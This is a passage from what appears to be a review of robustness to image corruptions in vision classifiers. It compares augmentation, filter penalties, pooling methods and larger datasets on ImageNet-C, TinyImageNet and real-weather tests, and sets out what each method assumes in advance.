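|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6 | 70.5 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 74.6 | 80.3 | 30.3 | 38.2 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 82.5 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| Generated images | 72.8 | 74.8 | 33.4 | 39.9 |
| Generated and stylised images, with further augmentation | 91.4 | 86.1 | 49.3 | 44.7 |

On TinyImageNet, AugMix beats mixup combined with CutMix by almost six points on the standard corruptions but loses by more than four points on the dissimilar ones. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on which set is used. Mixup and CutMix do not imitate camera faults, and on CIFAR-10 they gain three times as much on the dissimilar set as on the standard one.

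Training on noisy images can lose most of its benefit when the test noise is slightly different. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise. When they added noise to the test images directly, the training raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the published ImageNet-C files, which store the noisy pictures as JPEGs, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. The compression is hard for people to see, but it changes the noise enough that the network no longer handles it well.

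Tests of native methods on unfamiliar corruptions are rare. The closest evidence comes from Suppress and Diversify, Yang and colleagues' method, which uses altered images to select stable first-layer filters. On a ResNet-50, it lowered mean corruption error by 4.3 on ImageNet-C and by 3.9 when the same 15 corruptions were applied to a newer collection of photographs. The improvement was less than half as large on new corruptions, at 1.9 on those that imitate the three-dimensional structure of a scene and 1.2 on ImageNet-C̄. With AugMix added, the method made the result on ImageNet-C̄ slightly worse.

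The main experiments on the filter penalty, smoother downsampling and VOneNet used the standard corruption sets. These methods do not train on corrupted images, so they cannot overfit to particular corruptions the way noise training does, but their designers can still choose settings that happen to suit the benchmark.

### Natural changes

Benchmarks simulate fog by adding computer-generated haze to clear photographs. In real fog, distant objects fade more than near ones, lights glow and people drive differently. Kireev and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Taori and colleagues, which found that gains on artificial changes do not necessarily carry over to real ones. They also cite Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that robustness to artificial blur did help with naturally blurred photographs.

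Yang and colleagues used Suppress and Diversify to pretrain six systems that label every part of a driving scene, and scored them by how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones. The method raised the six systems' scores by an average of 4.1 points on artificially corrupted scenes, but by only 0.9 points on real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and one system accounted for most of that smaller gain. Mask2Former gained the most on artificial corruptions, 6.3 points, but lost 0.2 points on the real scenes.

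Lukasik and colleagues tested the filter penalty on sketches and on pictures redrawn in the style of paintings. With the penalty, accuracy on sketches rose from 65.3% to 66.4% for EfficientNet-B0 and from 71.5% to 73.8% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. On the restyled pictures, ConvNeXt-Tiny gained two points but EfficientNet-B0 lost almost five. These are single training runs, so the small gains on sketches are weak evidence that robustness carries over. ConvNeXt-Tiny improved on both tests but got worse on ImageNet-C, so corruption accuracy was a poor predictor of either result.

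### What larger datasets contribute

More varied data may help more than any change to the network. Kireev and colleagues cite work by Radford and colleagues, who trained a model on a very large collection of captioned images and substantially improved its robustness to corruptions and several other changes.

Whether this robustness is native is debatable. A large collection of images from the web probably contains sketches, blurred snapshots, heavily compressed files and photographs taken in fog, so many of these changes are not new to a network trained on it. Nobody generated these images to make the network robust, but by the strict definition, its robustness counts as native only for changes that are absent from the collection.

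Generated images avoid part of this problem because they imitate the original dataset. In experiments by Siedel and colleagues, adding generated images raised clean accuracy on TinyImageNet by 11.4 points and accuracy on both corruption sets by about nine. The network improved at the task overall, but the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy did not shrink. On CIFAR-10, the extra images added only 1.2 points on the standard corruptions. The generator for the TinyImageNet images was trained on ImageNet, so its images added information from a larger dataset.

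### What each method assumes

Lukasik and colleagues object that adversarial training requires knowing which attacks or corruptions a network will face. Native methods don't use examples of those changes, but most make their own assumptions. The table lists these assumptions, along with changes that each method has handled poorly or that its guarantee doesn't cover.

| Method | What it assumes in advance | Weak point |
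|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A norm and a budget | Fog and low contrast |
| Noise augmentation | A kind and strength of noise | Fog and low contrast |
| AugMix | A list of image operations | Corruptions unlike those operations |
| Input-gradient penalty | A norm, and a budget through the penalty's weight | Common corruptions |
| Lipschitz networks | A norm and roughly a radius | Changes beyond the radius |
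| Filter-frequency penalty | Coarse patterns are more reliable than fine ones | Low contrast, attacks on ImageNet |
| VOneNet | A model of the visual cortex | Fog and low contrast |
| Early freezing | The first layers are more stable early in training | Real bad weather |
| Blur pooling, ASAP | The sampling rule and a preference for smooth feature maps | Strong attacks on ImageNet |
| FrequencyLowCut pooling | Only the sampling rule | Attacks |

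Lukasik and colleagues designed the filter penalty to mimic a frequency shift they saw in adversarially trained networks. The method therefore relies on knowledge of adversarial attacks, even though the training data contained no attacked images.

A preference for low frequencies helps against noise but not against low contrast, as the four pixels 10, 8, 4 and 2 show. Noise of one brightness step can reverse the sign of their fine coefficient, −0.45, but not of their coarse one, 6.31, so a network becomes more stable by ignoring the fine one. Reducing the contrast to a quarter changes the pixels to 7, 6.5, 5.5 and 5, with a coarse coefficient of 1.58 and a fine one of −0.11. Both have shrunk by the same proportion and kept their signs, so ignoring fine detail gives no protection and leaves the network with less information when the whole signal is already weak.

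Researchers can also use knowledge of the test when they choose settings. Kireev and colleagues selected their small training budget using the test corruptions, although they got the same results with separate validation corruptions. Yang and colleagues used corrupted images to decide when to freeze or reset the first layers. A designer without such images would need another way to set a method's strength or timing.

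The sampling rule needs the least knowledge of the threat, since it follows from mathematics and applies to any signal. FrequencyLowCut pooling, which relies only on this rule, helped with image shifts and the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but gave little or no protection against attacks after clean training.
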